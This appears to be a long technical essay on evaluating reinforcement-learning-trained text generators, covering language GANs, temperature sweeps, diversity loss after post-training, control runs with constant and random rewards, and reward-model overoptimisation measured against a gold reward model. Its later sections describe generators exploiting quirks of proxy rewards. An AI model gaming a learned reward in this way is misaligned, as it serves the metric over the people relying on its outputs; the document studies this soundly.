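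*Improved Training of Mixture-of-Experts Language GANs* (Chai, Yin and Zhang, 2023) shows the same failure. It uses the total to measure the trade-off between quality and diversity on the SeqGAN oracle. (GANs, or generative adversarial networks, are the adversarial generators discussed so far.) At length 20, the paper's own generator, which does not use policy gradient, totals 10.90. The oracle's own samples score 5.75, so a perfect copy of the oracle would total 11.50, which is worse than the generator's total. The generator's data NLL of 5.07 is also too low. No generator can average less than 5.75 on fresh oracle samples, so this one had probably memorised some of the sequences it was scored on.

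The older generators in the same table are more informative. Maximum likelihood totals 15.02, SeqGAN 15.00, RankGAN 15.01 and MaliGAN, another adversarial generator, 15.03. SeqGAN's oracle NLL is 0.42 better than the baseline's, and its data NLL is 0.65 worse. The totals are each method's best, so they need not come from the same checkpoint as the separate scores. If SeqGAN also has lower entropy than the baseline, an equal total means its two divergences from the oracle add up to more than the baseline's.

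### Sampling temperature as a control

Dividing the logits by a temperature $\alpha$ below 1 before the softmax lowers a generator's entropy without using a reward. At $\alpha=1$ nothing changes, lower values concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and near zero the generator always picks its top token. Squaring and rescaling the three probabilities in the sky example was equivalent to setting $\alpha=0.5$.

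This makes temperature a natural control for reinforcement learning. If a maximum-likelihood generator at a lower temperature matches the trained one, the reward has bought nothing that a sampling setting could not. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, ran this control on the SeqGAN oracle, at length 20:

| Generator | Oracle NLL |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
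| Inverse reinforcement learning | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, $\alpha=1.0$ | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, $\alpha=0.4$ | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, $\alpha=0.001$ | 4.58 |

The baseline goes from last place to first without further training, and its two low-temperature scores are below the 5.75 of the oracle's own samples. At $\alpha=0.001$ it generates the same sequence every time, so its entropy is practically zero and, by the identity, nearly all of the 4.58 nats per token is divergence from the oracle. Oracle NLL is therefore not a useful way to rank generators at these temperatures.

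That result discredits the measure but doesn't show which generator is better. To compare generators, Caccia and colleagues proposed a temperature sweep. The evaluator samples from each generator at many temperatures and plots quality against variety, producing a curve for each generator instead of a point. If one generator has higher quality at every level of variety, it is better for any use. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much variety the user needs.

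On the synthetic test, Caccia and colleagues compared generators on two axes, oracle NLL and the data NLL on held-out sequences. They built their own policy-gradient generator with optional improvements from several earlier papers and searched 300 configurations. This generator beat the official SeqGAN and LeakGAN code. The maximum-likelihood generator got only a sixth as many trials but still had the better curve throughout. Only CoT, an adversarial-style method that does not use reinforcement learning, matched it.

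Two details suggest why. The generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, and its data NLL jumped. The best adversarial configurations also had the smallest learning rates and a lot of pre-training, so they stayed close to the baseline. Much of the improvement in sample quality that earlier papers reported could therefore come from the drop in entropy.

The sweep has a technical weakness because it changes the temperature of each token's distribution, not of whole sequences. Suppose a first token A has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, while B has probability 0.4 and a single continuation. The most likely sequence starts with B (0.4, against 0.06 for each one starting with A). Squaring the sequence probabilities would make 82 per cent of sequences start with B, but squaring token by token makes 69 per cent start with A. Caccia and colleagues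 tried two less biased methods: a randomised beam search, which keeps several partial sequences at once, and discarding samples to which the generator gave low probability. Both gave slightly better trade-offs, but beam search moves in large jumps and discarding samples becomes exponentially slow. Temperature takes little compute to change and can be varied smoothly, which matters more than a slightly better trade-off for a control that people should run every time.

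### Real text, where nobody knows the oracle

The exact identity can't be evaluated on real text because $p(x)$ is unknown. Evaluators instead score generated text against real text to measure quality, and real text against generated text to measure coverage.

Shi and colleagues did this with BLEU. Forward BLEU scores the generated texts with the test set as the reference. Backward BLEU scores the test set with the generated texts as the reference. On image captions, counting sequences of up to two tokens, they found:

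| | Forward BLEU-2 | Backward BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| SeqGAN | 0.821 | 0.682 |
| LeakGAN | 0.914 | 0.790 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.829 | 0.868 |
| Real captions | 0.836 | 0.869 |

LeakGAN scored higher than real captions on forward BLEU, including for sequences of up to five tokens, but people took only 54 per cent of its captions for real, against 73 per cent of the real captions. The backward scores show that LeakGAN lost variety, and that SeqGAN lost more for a smaller gain in forward BLEU. Shi and colleagues combined the two directions in a harmonic mean, which has the same problem as the summed NLL. For sequences of up to three tokens, LeakGAN scores 0.695 and real captions score 0.690.

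BLEU also misses some kinds of failure entirely. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, imitated mode collapse by taking real sentences from fewer and fewer topics. Neither BLEU nor self-BLEU, which compares generated texts with one another, detected the missing topics, but the reverse language-model score and the Fréchet distance did. For the reverse language-model score, the evaluator trains a fresh language model on the generated text and tests it on real text. The Fréchet distance compares the averages and spreads of sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) for real and generated text. Neither of these two measures detects a generator that has memorised its training set.

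*Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) gives an even plainer example with a 5-gram model, which picks each word based on only the previous four. The model got a BLEU-5 of 20.67, against 20.73 for the training data, and slightly better variety on self-BLEU, but its text was very poor.

#### Does careful tuning change the verdict?

Semeniuta and colleagues fixed most of the statistical problems of the earlier comparisons. They tried 100 random settings for each method, retrained the best configuration seven times, and reported averages with their spread. Their data were 600,000 short English sentences. The table compares the baseline with two policy-gradient variants of SeqGAN. The language-model score measures the quality of the samples using a model trained on real text.

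| | Maximum likelihood | SeqGAN, one reward per text | SeqGAN, a reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model score (lower is better) | 28.7 | 27.1 | 37.5 |
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | 3.37 | 3.49 | 3.27 |
| Reverse language-model score (lower is better) | 80.3 | 94.6 | 80.7 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 0.273 | 0.316 | 0.364 |
| Distinct four-token sequences | 43,500 | 34,900 | 56,200 |

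The version with one reward per text is slightly ahead of the baseline on both quality measures and clearly behind on coverage. Its lead in human ratings is 0.12, with a spread of 0.22 across its own reruns, so that lead could be chance. The version with a reward per token has more distinct sequences than the baseline but lower quality. It is hard to say whether either variant does more than move along the baseline's own curve of quality against variety without a temperature sweep, which is the main thing Caccia and colleagues added. The search also gave a similar result to theirs. Ranked by Fréchet distance, the best adversarial runs used the lowest learning rate available, which amounts to hardly any adversarial training.

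A reasonable objection to both studies is that, if the best adversarial generators barely leave their pre-trained starting point, the comparison is weak evidence of what a generator can learn from a learned reward. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues removed the maximum-likelihood pre-training. Their generator, ScratchGAN, is trained only on the scores a discriminator gives to every token, using the REINFORCE gradient with very large batches and a heavily regularised discriminator. It does get some help from word embeddings pre-trained on other text, which both networks share. With the final settings, none of 50 random seeds diverged or collapsed.

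On news sentences, ScratchGAN reached a perplexity of 154 on held-out text, compared with 42 for maximum likelihood and 5,725 for a random model. In nats per word these are 5.04, 3.74 and 8.65, so ScratchGAN closed about three quarters of the gap between the random model and maximum likelihood without any next-token training. This suggests that a learned reward can carry information about language, although some of that information came from the pre-trained embeddings. ScratchGAN was also slightly better than maximum likelihood on a version of the Fréchet distance, and remained so when the temperature varied. But maximum likelihood's samples were more diverse by the reverse language-model score, and its perplexity advantage of 1.3 nats per word is large, though perplexity favours maximum likelihood because it trains on exactly that quantity. I think the two methods make different trade-offs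 and neither wins overall.

### When one good output is enough

Pang and He (2020) argue in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* that lost variety, which this section treats as a drawback, isn't much of one for many tasks. A person who wants a translation or a summary usually needs one good version, so a generator that can't produce the other acceptable versions is no worse for that user.

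GOLD is a policy-gradient method that learns from human-written reference texts and gives more weight to tokens that already have high probability under the generator. On the task of writing a question about a passage, it raised BLEU from 14.23 to 16.10 and also raised perplexity on held-out references from 29 to 158, which is a much worse data NLL. But when both methods started from a stronger pre-trained network, human raters preferred GOLD's questions in 38 per cent of 200 comparisons and the baseline's in 28.5 per cent, with the rest tied.

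GOLD's results with greedy decoding, where the generator always takes its most likely token, suggest that GOLD did more than sharpen the generator. Greedy decoding removes the randomness from both generators, so neither can gain by being sharper, but GOLD still scored 16.06 on the development set, compared with 14.13 for the baseline. GOLD's outputs also stayed varied across inputs. Its news summaries used 18,846 distinct words, compared with 19,071 for the baseline.

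So quality alone can be the right target when each input needs one output. Pang and He make an exception for creative writing, and they warn that in open-ended dialogue a generator could end up giving one common, bland reply. Quality alone is also not enough for the SeqGAN test, which has no input, so a generator with only one good output would produce the same text every time.

### Lost variety in current language models

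Language models trained on human preferences show the same pattern at a larger scale. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compared two versions of Llama-3-8B. The base version, which has only learned to predict text, produced 3.15 times as many distinct clusters of answers as the version trained to be a helpful assistant. The assistant's answers scored 5.95 times higher for quality on a reward model. That ratio depends on where the reward scale puts its zero, so the direction of the result means more than its size.

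A comparison of the first and last models can't show which training stage removed the variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, all at the same temperature, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The stages are supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), DPO (direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model) and reinforcement learning. Changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety:

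| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety happened before reinforcement learning started, so it would be wrong here to blame the policy gradient for the whole difference between the base and final models. However, the reinforcement learning for Think and Instruct used automatic checks as its reward, with no KL penalty, so the result doesn't rule out a larger loss from learned preference rewards. The RL-Zero models also improved much less, solving 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school maths problems, against 93 per cent for Think and 56 per cent for the base model. Averages also hide some large effects. On the same problems, the reinforcement-learning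 stage of Instruct removed 37 per cent of the base model's variety.

Some variety is lost because the generator makes fewer mistakes. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83 per cent of the drop remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On maths, 57 to 64 per cent remained, and on two programming tests, 38 per cent and less than 10 per cent. This check is a useful addition to the older methods, which did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

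When a model's correct answers are less varied, users gain less from sampling several answers and taking the most common one. Two of the models had the same accuracy on algebra problems, about 49 per cent, but one had twice the variety among its correct answers. Majority voting improved the more varied model by 15 per cent and the other by 7 per cent.

The choice of measure matters as much as it did in 2018. On creative-writing prompts, the Think version's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so an evaluator who counted only word sequences would have reported a large gain in variety.

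Developers can spot lost variety earlier by tracking entropy, which they can log at every training step. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps of reinforcement learning, and the agent stopped exploring. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that entropy tends to fall when the rewarded answers are ones the model already gives often, and to rise when they are rare. In the sky example, rewarding the rare word "loud" raised entropy from 1.03 to 1.08 nats. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt, collapses entropy, while the related methods DAPO and GSPO partly preserve it.

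Raising the sampling temperature after training does not restore lost variety without lowering quality. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tested this on a small instruction-tuned model to see whether more varied samples would make voting more useful. At a temperature of 1.5, the loss in quality was almost five times the gain from voting, and the result was worse than a single answer at the default setting. Researchers still sweep temperature to compare training methods. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared a fine-tuning method based on annotated data with standard fine-tuning at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1. The annotated model's stories were more diverse across the whole range, so choosing a different temperature in that range would not have reversed the comparison.

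## Checking that training raises the learned reward

If the reward function stays fixed, an evaluator can easily check that training raises the learned reward by scoring samples from each checkpoint and seeing whether the average rises by more than the sampling noise. But if the reward function trains alongside the generator, as SeqGAN's discriminator does, the average can fall while the generator improves.

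### Why the logged reward can fall

SeqGAN's discriminator trains on equal numbers of real and generated texts. Write $p$ for the distribution of the data and $q$ for that of the generator. The loss that Yu and colleagues use is then smallest when the discriminator gives each text $y$ the score

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}.$$

A discriminator that has learned nothing scores every text at 0.5. As it learns, its scores move towards $D^*$ and the average score of generated texts drops, even if the generator hasn't changed. Under $D^*$ that average is at most 0.5, and only a generator that matches the data distribution exactly reaches it. A logged reward of 0.5 could therefore come from a perfect generator or from a discriminator that has learned nothing.

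Let $\bar R_k(q)$ be the average reward of generator $q$ under the reward version in use at checkpoint $k$. The change in the logged reward between two checkpoints has two parts:

$$\bar R_{k+1}(q_{k+1})-\bar R_k(q_k)=\underbrace{\bar R_k(q_{k+1})-\bar R_k(q_k)}_{\text{the generator changed}}+\underbrace{\bar R_{k+1}(q_{k+1})-\bar R_k(q_{k+1})}_{\text{the reward changed}}.$$

Only the part of the change in learned reward that is due to the generator shows whether the optimiser worked. To measure it, developers have to save the reward function along with the generator at every checkpoint, then score samples from each saved generator with each saved reward function.

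This constructed case uses the sky example, with an oracle that gives "blue" probability 0.6, "grey" 0.3 and "loud" 0.1. Over three checkpoints, the generator's probability for "blue" rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3, "grey" stays at 0.3, and "loud" falls from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0.4. The first discriminator is barely trained and scores "blue" at 0.55, "grey" at 0.50 and "loud" at 0.45. The second gives 0.60, 0.50 and 0.35. The third gives 0.67, 0.50 and 0.20, which makes it the best possible discriminator against the third generator. A training log would contain the figures in bold.

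| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward version 1 | **0.475** | 0.485 | 0.495 |
| Reward version 2 | 0.420 | **0.445** | 0.470 |
| Reward version 3 | 0.337 | 0.383 | **0.430** |
| Oracle NLL (nats) | 1.79 | 1.61 | 1.44 |

Every row rises from left to right and the oracle NLL improves, so the fall in logged reward from 0.475 to 0.430 does not mean the run failed. Between the first two checkpoints, the generator's progress raised the logged reward by 0.010 and the discriminator's progress lowered it by 0.040.

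Real grids are often less regular. Early reward versions weren't trained on the later generators' texts, so they may miss new kinds of mistake. Late versions may no longer detect the mistakes of early generators and may score their texts too high. A rise in every row is good evidence that training raised the reward. If the average rises only under the version that was current at the time, the optimiser increased that version's reward but the gain didn't last. The grid takes little compute, since each checkpoint needs only one set of samples and no further training.

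The averages in a row can rise because the generator has collapsed. In the example, a generator that always writes "blue" gets the highest possible average under all three versions.

### Moving and frozen rewards

Retraining the discriminator makes the reward hard to interpret but also harder to exploit. When SeqGAN's generator starts producing a kind of text that the current discriminator wrongly scores as real, the next round of discriminator training includes that text as negative examples, which should lower its score.

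The reward of Shi and colleagues moves as well, and its level is arbitrary. They refit it ten times for each generator update. Because they treat a text's probability as proportional to $\exp(R(y))$, the reward defines the distribution

$$p_R(y)=\frac{\exp(R(y))}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding 5 to the reward of every text multiplies $Z$ by $e^5$ and leaves every probability as it was, so the data cannot determine the overall level of the reward. A logged average that climbs from 2 to 7 between rounds might mean nothing. The gap between the average reward of real texts and that of generated texts is more useful, because the arbitrary constant cancels. But refitting can also stretch or compress the gap, so an evaluator still needs the full grid.

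In *Expert-based reward function training*, Toyama, Iwasawa and colleagues (2018) trained the reward before the generator. Their reward function is trained to tell real sequences from edited copies of them, without using any of the generator's own texts. The reward can stay frozen while the generator trains, so scores from any two checkpoints are comparable. They report a gain of 3.02 nats over maximum likelihood on the synthetic oracle, compared with 0.42 for SeqGAN.

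If the baseline is near the 9.04 of the original SeqGAN test, that very large gain would bring the generator to about 6.0, close to the 5.75 of the oracle's own samples. A loss of variety could also produce such a number, so the result needs an entropy measurement beside it. Toyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) later argue in *GIRL* that learning the reward from the generator's samples prevents developers from tracking its progress quantitatively. They report that a reward learned without those samples makes such tracking possible and beats their baselines.

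A frozen reward covers only the mistakes in its training data. For example, if the edits swap single words, the reward function may learn to detect a misplaced word but not a generator that writes the same correct sentence every time. Training the generator won't correct this, because the reward no longer changes. The frozen reward models behind most chatbots have the same weakness.

### Mean reward and the training objective

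When the training objective includes an entropy bonus, as in the work of Shi and colleagues, or a KL penalty, the objective can rise while the mean reward falls, even when the optimiser is working correctly.

Suppose the reward $R$ is 1 for "blue" and 0 for "grey" and "loud", and the objective is mean reward plus entropy. A generator that writes "blue" with probability 0.9 and each other word with probability 0.05 has a mean reward of 0.90 and an entropy of 0.39, so its objective is 1.29. The best generator under this objective gives each word a probability proportional to $\exp(R)$, which is 0.58 for "blue" and 0.21 for each other word. Its mean reward is 0.58, but its entropy is 0.98, so its objective is 1.55. A developer who saw the mean reward fall from 0.90 to 0.58 might stop a successful run.

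Shi and colleagues' objective has a further complication because the reward keeps changing. It equals a negative KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(y)]+H(q)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_R)+\log Z.$$

$\log Z$ changes whenever the reward is refitted, even if the generator stays the same. An evaluator can estimate $Z$ by averaging $\exp(R(y))/q(y)$ over the generator's samples and subtract $\log Z$ from the objective. The arbitrary constant in the reward cancels here as well. However, a few samples with very large weights can dominate the average over samples.

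With a KL penalty, the objective is $\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q_0)$, where $q_0$ is the starting generator and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so if $\beta$ is fixed and the objective is above its starting value, the mean reward must be too. But the two can move in opposite directions between later checkpoints. For example, with $\beta=0.05$, a checkpoint with a mean reward of 0.80 and a KL divergence of 5 nats has an objective of 0.55. If the next checkpoint has a mean reward of 0.75 and a KL divergence of 2 nats, its objective is 0.65.

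Some systems also adjust $\beta$ during training. If $\beta$ doubled to 0.10 at the second checkpoint, the objective would drop from 0.65 to 0.55 without any change in the generator. Developers should therefore log the mean reward, the KL divergence, the entropy and the current value of $\beta$ separately. Some training logs use the name "reward" for a value that already includes the penalty, so it is worth checking what the logged value includes before interpreting the curve.

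*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (2022) gives an example with real text. The paper introduces RL4LMs, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning. In one task, GPT-2, a small language model, reads the start of a film review and continues it in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplies the reward, and perplexity measures how natural the text is. The paper plots reward and perplexity on validation data during training, for PPO and for the library's own algorithm, NLPO, which also stops the generator from sampling unlikely tokens.

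Without the KL penalty, both algorithms easily reached a high reward, but perplexity rose. With the penalty, the reward was lower and the text stayed more natural. The penalised runs were optimising the reward and the penalty together, so their lower reward alone does not show that the penalty weakened the optimiser. NLPO with the penalty best balanced reward and naturalness.

The usual estimate of the KL divergence averages $\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_0$ over sampled tokens, where $\pi_\theta$ is the trained generator and $\pi_0$ the starting one. The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign in its penalty, so an implementation that subtracts it as printed would reward the generator for drifting away from $\pi_0$.

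The same paper has a useful way to check whether a gain is specific to the score used as the reward. For one task, writing a sentence that contains a given set of concepts, it trains a separate generator on each of six automatic scores and evaluates every generator on all the available metrics. If training on one score raises only that score, the optimiser works but the generator has probably learned a quirk of the metric.

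### Control runs

To find out whether the reward caused a change in quality, an experimenter needs further runs that replace only one part of the procedure.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Constant reward | Whether reinforcing the generator's own samples is enough to produce the gain |
| Random reward | Whether noisy updates of the usual size are enough |
| More likelihood training | Whether extra training on the data is enough |
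| Oracle score as the reward | Whether the optimiser could succeed with a correct reward |

With a constant reward, the average policy gradient is zero, because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]=0$, but single updates still make the generator more concentrated on average, even though the reward contains no information. In the sky example, the starting probabilities are 0.2 for "loud", 0.5 for "blue" and 0.3 for "grey". If every word gets a reward of 1, with no baseline and a step size of 1, whichever word the generator samples becomes more likely. Averaged over the three possible samples, the change in each logit is exactly zero, but one update lowers the entropy from 1.03 to 0.92 nats and raises the probability of the most likely word from 0.50 to 0.60.

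When the reward is constant, subtracting the mean reward as a baseline makes every advantage zero, which removes this effect. Most current systems use a baseline, so a constant reward is an uninformative control for them and a random reward is better. The fairest version shuffles the real learned rewards among the answers to each prompt. This keeps the size and spread of the updates and breaks only the link between an answer and its score.

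In the likelihood control, the baseline should get as many additional updates as the reinforcement-learning run and the same checkpoint selection. A flat likelihood curve before the switch to reinforcement learning, like the 80 flat epochs in ChenChengKuan's run, makes this explanation unlikely but doesn't replace the control.

The last control tests whether poor results come from a weak optimiser or a bad reward. In a synthetic test, the experimenter can train the generator directly on the oracle's own score, $\log p(y)$. That score alone would favour a collapsed generator, so the run should also include the entropy term. Maximising their sum is the same as minimising the generator's KL divergence from the oracle. If the divergence hardly falls, the problem lies in the optimiser, its settings or the size of the network, and a better learned reward is unlikely to help much. If it falls here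 but not with the learned reward, the learned reward is probably at fault. A learned reward can still outperform the oracle's score, because an inaccurate reward can sometimes train a generator faster than the true one, as Shang and colleagues proved. Training speed also depends on how much the scores vary between samples.

### Constant rewards in machine translation

Choshen, Fox and colleagues ran the constant-reward control on a German-to-English translation system in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019). Policy-gradient training raised the pre-trained system's BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73 when BLEU was the reward, and to 30.72 when the reward was a constant 1. Several other reward functions gave scores between 30.73 and 30.84.

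Choshen and colleagues explain this by the concentration effect from the sky example, which they call the peakiness effect. In a simulation on 10,000 next-token distributions from a real translation system, a single update with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. In the real system, training with the BLEU reward lowered it from 3.45 to 2.82. The peakiness effect may also explain why Caccia and colleagues found that lowering the sampling temperature gives gains like those of adversarial training. When Choshen and colleagues subtracted a baseline that made the expected reward zero, the system stopped learning, as one would expect if the peakiness effect had caused the gain.

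Another simulation tested the optimiser with a correct reward. The generator chose one token from a vocabulary of 30,715. The best token had a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most likely at the start had a reward of 1, and all others had a reward of 0. After 100,000 updates, the best token became the most likely only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability barely changed even after a million updates. Since the reward was correct, the failure came from the optimiser. This matters in practice because, when the real system's top choice was wrong, the correct token was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

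In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied that Choshen and colleagues had tested the reward where there was little left to learn. They compared a system that had already trained on the kind of text used for reinforcement learning with one that had trained on a different kind and had to adapt. The scores below are BLEU averages over three runs, except the starting scores, which come from one model.

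| Training | Familiar text | New kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Training on its own translations | – | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward and baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on reference translations | – | 29.38 |

On familiar text nothing helps much, so a constant reward could easily look as good as a real one. On the new kind of text, the BLEU reward added 2.3 points without a baseline and 4.2 with one, while the constant reward added nothing. The run on the system's own translations also shows that new source sentences were not enough to improve the system.

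Peakiness doesn't explain these gains either. On the new kind of text, the constant reward increased the probability of the most likely token by 115 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for plain policy gradient, but didn't improve BLEU. The constant reward's peakiness and BLEU figures probably come from different checkpoints, which weakens this comparison a little. Its scores equal the starting model's to two decimal places and don't vary across runs, which suggests that model selection returned to the starting checkpoint after the scores got worse. But when Kiegeland and Kreutzer used a tenth of the learning rate, the constant reward still gained only 0.09 points on average.

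Because BLEU was both the reward and the measure of quality here, these runs also test the optimiser. Supervised training showed that BLEU could improve by at least 9.0 points. Plain policy gradient achieved a quarter of that gain, and the version with a baseline achieved just under half. Minimum risk training, which samples several translations of each sentence (five in this case) and compares them, achieved three quarters. The baseline and the comparison between samples both allow an update to make bad translations less likely. Without either, a BLEU reward between 0 and 1 can only make sampled translations more likely. So part of the weakness that Choshen and colleagues found seems to come from the plain form of the algorithm.

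Minimum risk training does not maximise the mean reward. Choshen and colleagues prove this with a generator that has one parameter, $\theta$, and three outputs with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5. The mean reward is highest at $\theta=0.25$, but minimum risk training settles near 0.295. The difference in mean reward is tiny in this example, 0.560 instead of 0.563, but it is a reason to measure the reward directly rather than assume that an algorithm raises it.

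I find the reply convincing on its main point, that an informative reward can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that Choshen and colleagues' own gain of 0.42 came from the reward. Their constant-reward result is still a good reason to run that control whenever a gain is small.

### Random rewards in mathematical reasoning

A similar dispute began in 2025 over large language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The rewards there come from automatic checks of the final answer, but the same controls apply. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards unrelated to correctness. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, random rewards raised the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

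Training with a random reward raised accuracy by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the 29.1 points gained with the correct reward. The mean of a random reward can't rise with training, since no answer earns more than any other on average, so accuracy improved without any increase in the reward. An experimenter who had run only the correct reward would have seen reward and accuracy rise together, and might have credited the reward with all 29.1 points. If the two effects add, 7.7 of those points depend on the correct reward.

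The effect did not extend to Llama and OLMo2 models, which improved little or got worse with random rewards. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics contest. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues' explanation is that clipping strengthens the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. PPO and similar methods use clipping to limit how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, upward updates stop counting once the token reaches 1.2 times its old probability, but downward updates still count. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, while one at 0.9 never reaches it because it would need a probability of 1.08. Random upward and downward updates should cancel out, but clipping removes some of the upward ones for rare tokens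 and none for very common tokens. The model therefore drifts towards what it already does, which helps if its usual method is good.

Another explanation is that the model saw the test problems in pre-training (contamination). Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 when given 60 per cent of the text of each problem, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea with the hypothesis that training on uninformative rewards (random rewards, rewards for format alone and rewards for wrong answers) leads Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

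The remaining explanation is that strong models can improve under random rewards whether or not they have seen the test. Its supporters calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal, and they report gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* finds that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. The paper also argues against contamination in its own experiments, because none of its training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But those datasets were used for reinforcement learning, and a model could still have memorised the test problems.

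*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. Contamination looks like the best explanation for much of the original MATH-500 result, given the reconstruction figures and the weak gains on AIME 2025, but it doesn't easily explain the gains on other models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains OLMo-2, one of those other models, on coin-toss rewards. In one experiment, the prompts contained random tokens instead of a problem, either alone or after an instruction to solve the maths problem. The model responded differently in the two cases, although neither the prompts nor the rewards contained any mathematics. In another experiment, two starting models trained on identical texts with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. The proposed explanation is that a prompt can draw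 out useful behaviour the model already has, and some random updates happen to reinforce it. A random-reward control therefore has to use the same starting model and prompts as the run it checks.

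## Plotting the learned reward against a gold reward model

A learned reward can improve a generator early in training and damage it later. Finding the turning point requires quality scores at many checkpoints, which a gold reward model can provide. Gao and colleagues designed the test that most later studies follow. Nearly all research on overoptimisation uses synthetic gold rewards because human evaluation can't deliver scores during a run, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025).

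### The design of the test

The test has five steps:

1. The gold model is a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project on training language models to follow instructions.
2. The generator writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model marks the answer it scores higher as preferred. This gives 100,000 comparisons, 10,000 of which the researchers hold back for validation.
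3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learn from the other 90,000.
4. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters, which has already learned to imitate human-written answers, trains on each proxy with PPO. In parallel runs, best-of-n selection replaces the training.
5. The gold model scores the resulting answers.

The gold model replaces human labellers in step 2 and human judges in step 5, so any gap between the proxy and gold rewards comes from the proxy's failure to learn the gold model's scoring.

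Preference data leave each reward model's zero point arbitrary, so two models' scores need a common zero before they can be compared on one plot. Gao and colleagues subtract from each model's scores the average it gives to the starting generator, so all curves begin at zero. They also scale the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. The proxy models' training labels record which answer won but not by how much, which puts their scores on the wrong scale, so they are rescaled on held-out pairs using the gold model's probabilities. Without these adjustments, a gap between the curves could come from mismatched units.

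The curves also average over many prompts, because a single prompt gives an erratic picture. The paper lists the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

| Samples to choose from | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

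The gold model correctly scores the pothole above the sponge. The name "gold" refers to the model's role in the test and doesn't imply that the model is accurate.

### Why the axis is the square root of KL divergence

The KL divergence from the starting generator is a better horizontal axis than the number of training steps, because a higher learning rate can change the generator by the same amount in fewer steps. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain why researchers plot its square root in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The KL divergence starts at its minimum, zero, so a small change in the generator raises it in proportion to the square of the change. The average reward does not start at a minimum or maximum, because nobody has optimised the generator for it yet, so it changes in direct proportion to the change in the generator.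 Early in training, reward should therefore grow in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

The sky example shows the same pattern. An update towards "blue" with a step size of 0.5 raises the average reward by 0.047 and moves the generator to a KL divergence of 0.0045 nats from its starting point. Doubling the step size to 1 doubles the reward gain to 0.094 and roughly quadruples the divergence to 0.018 nats.

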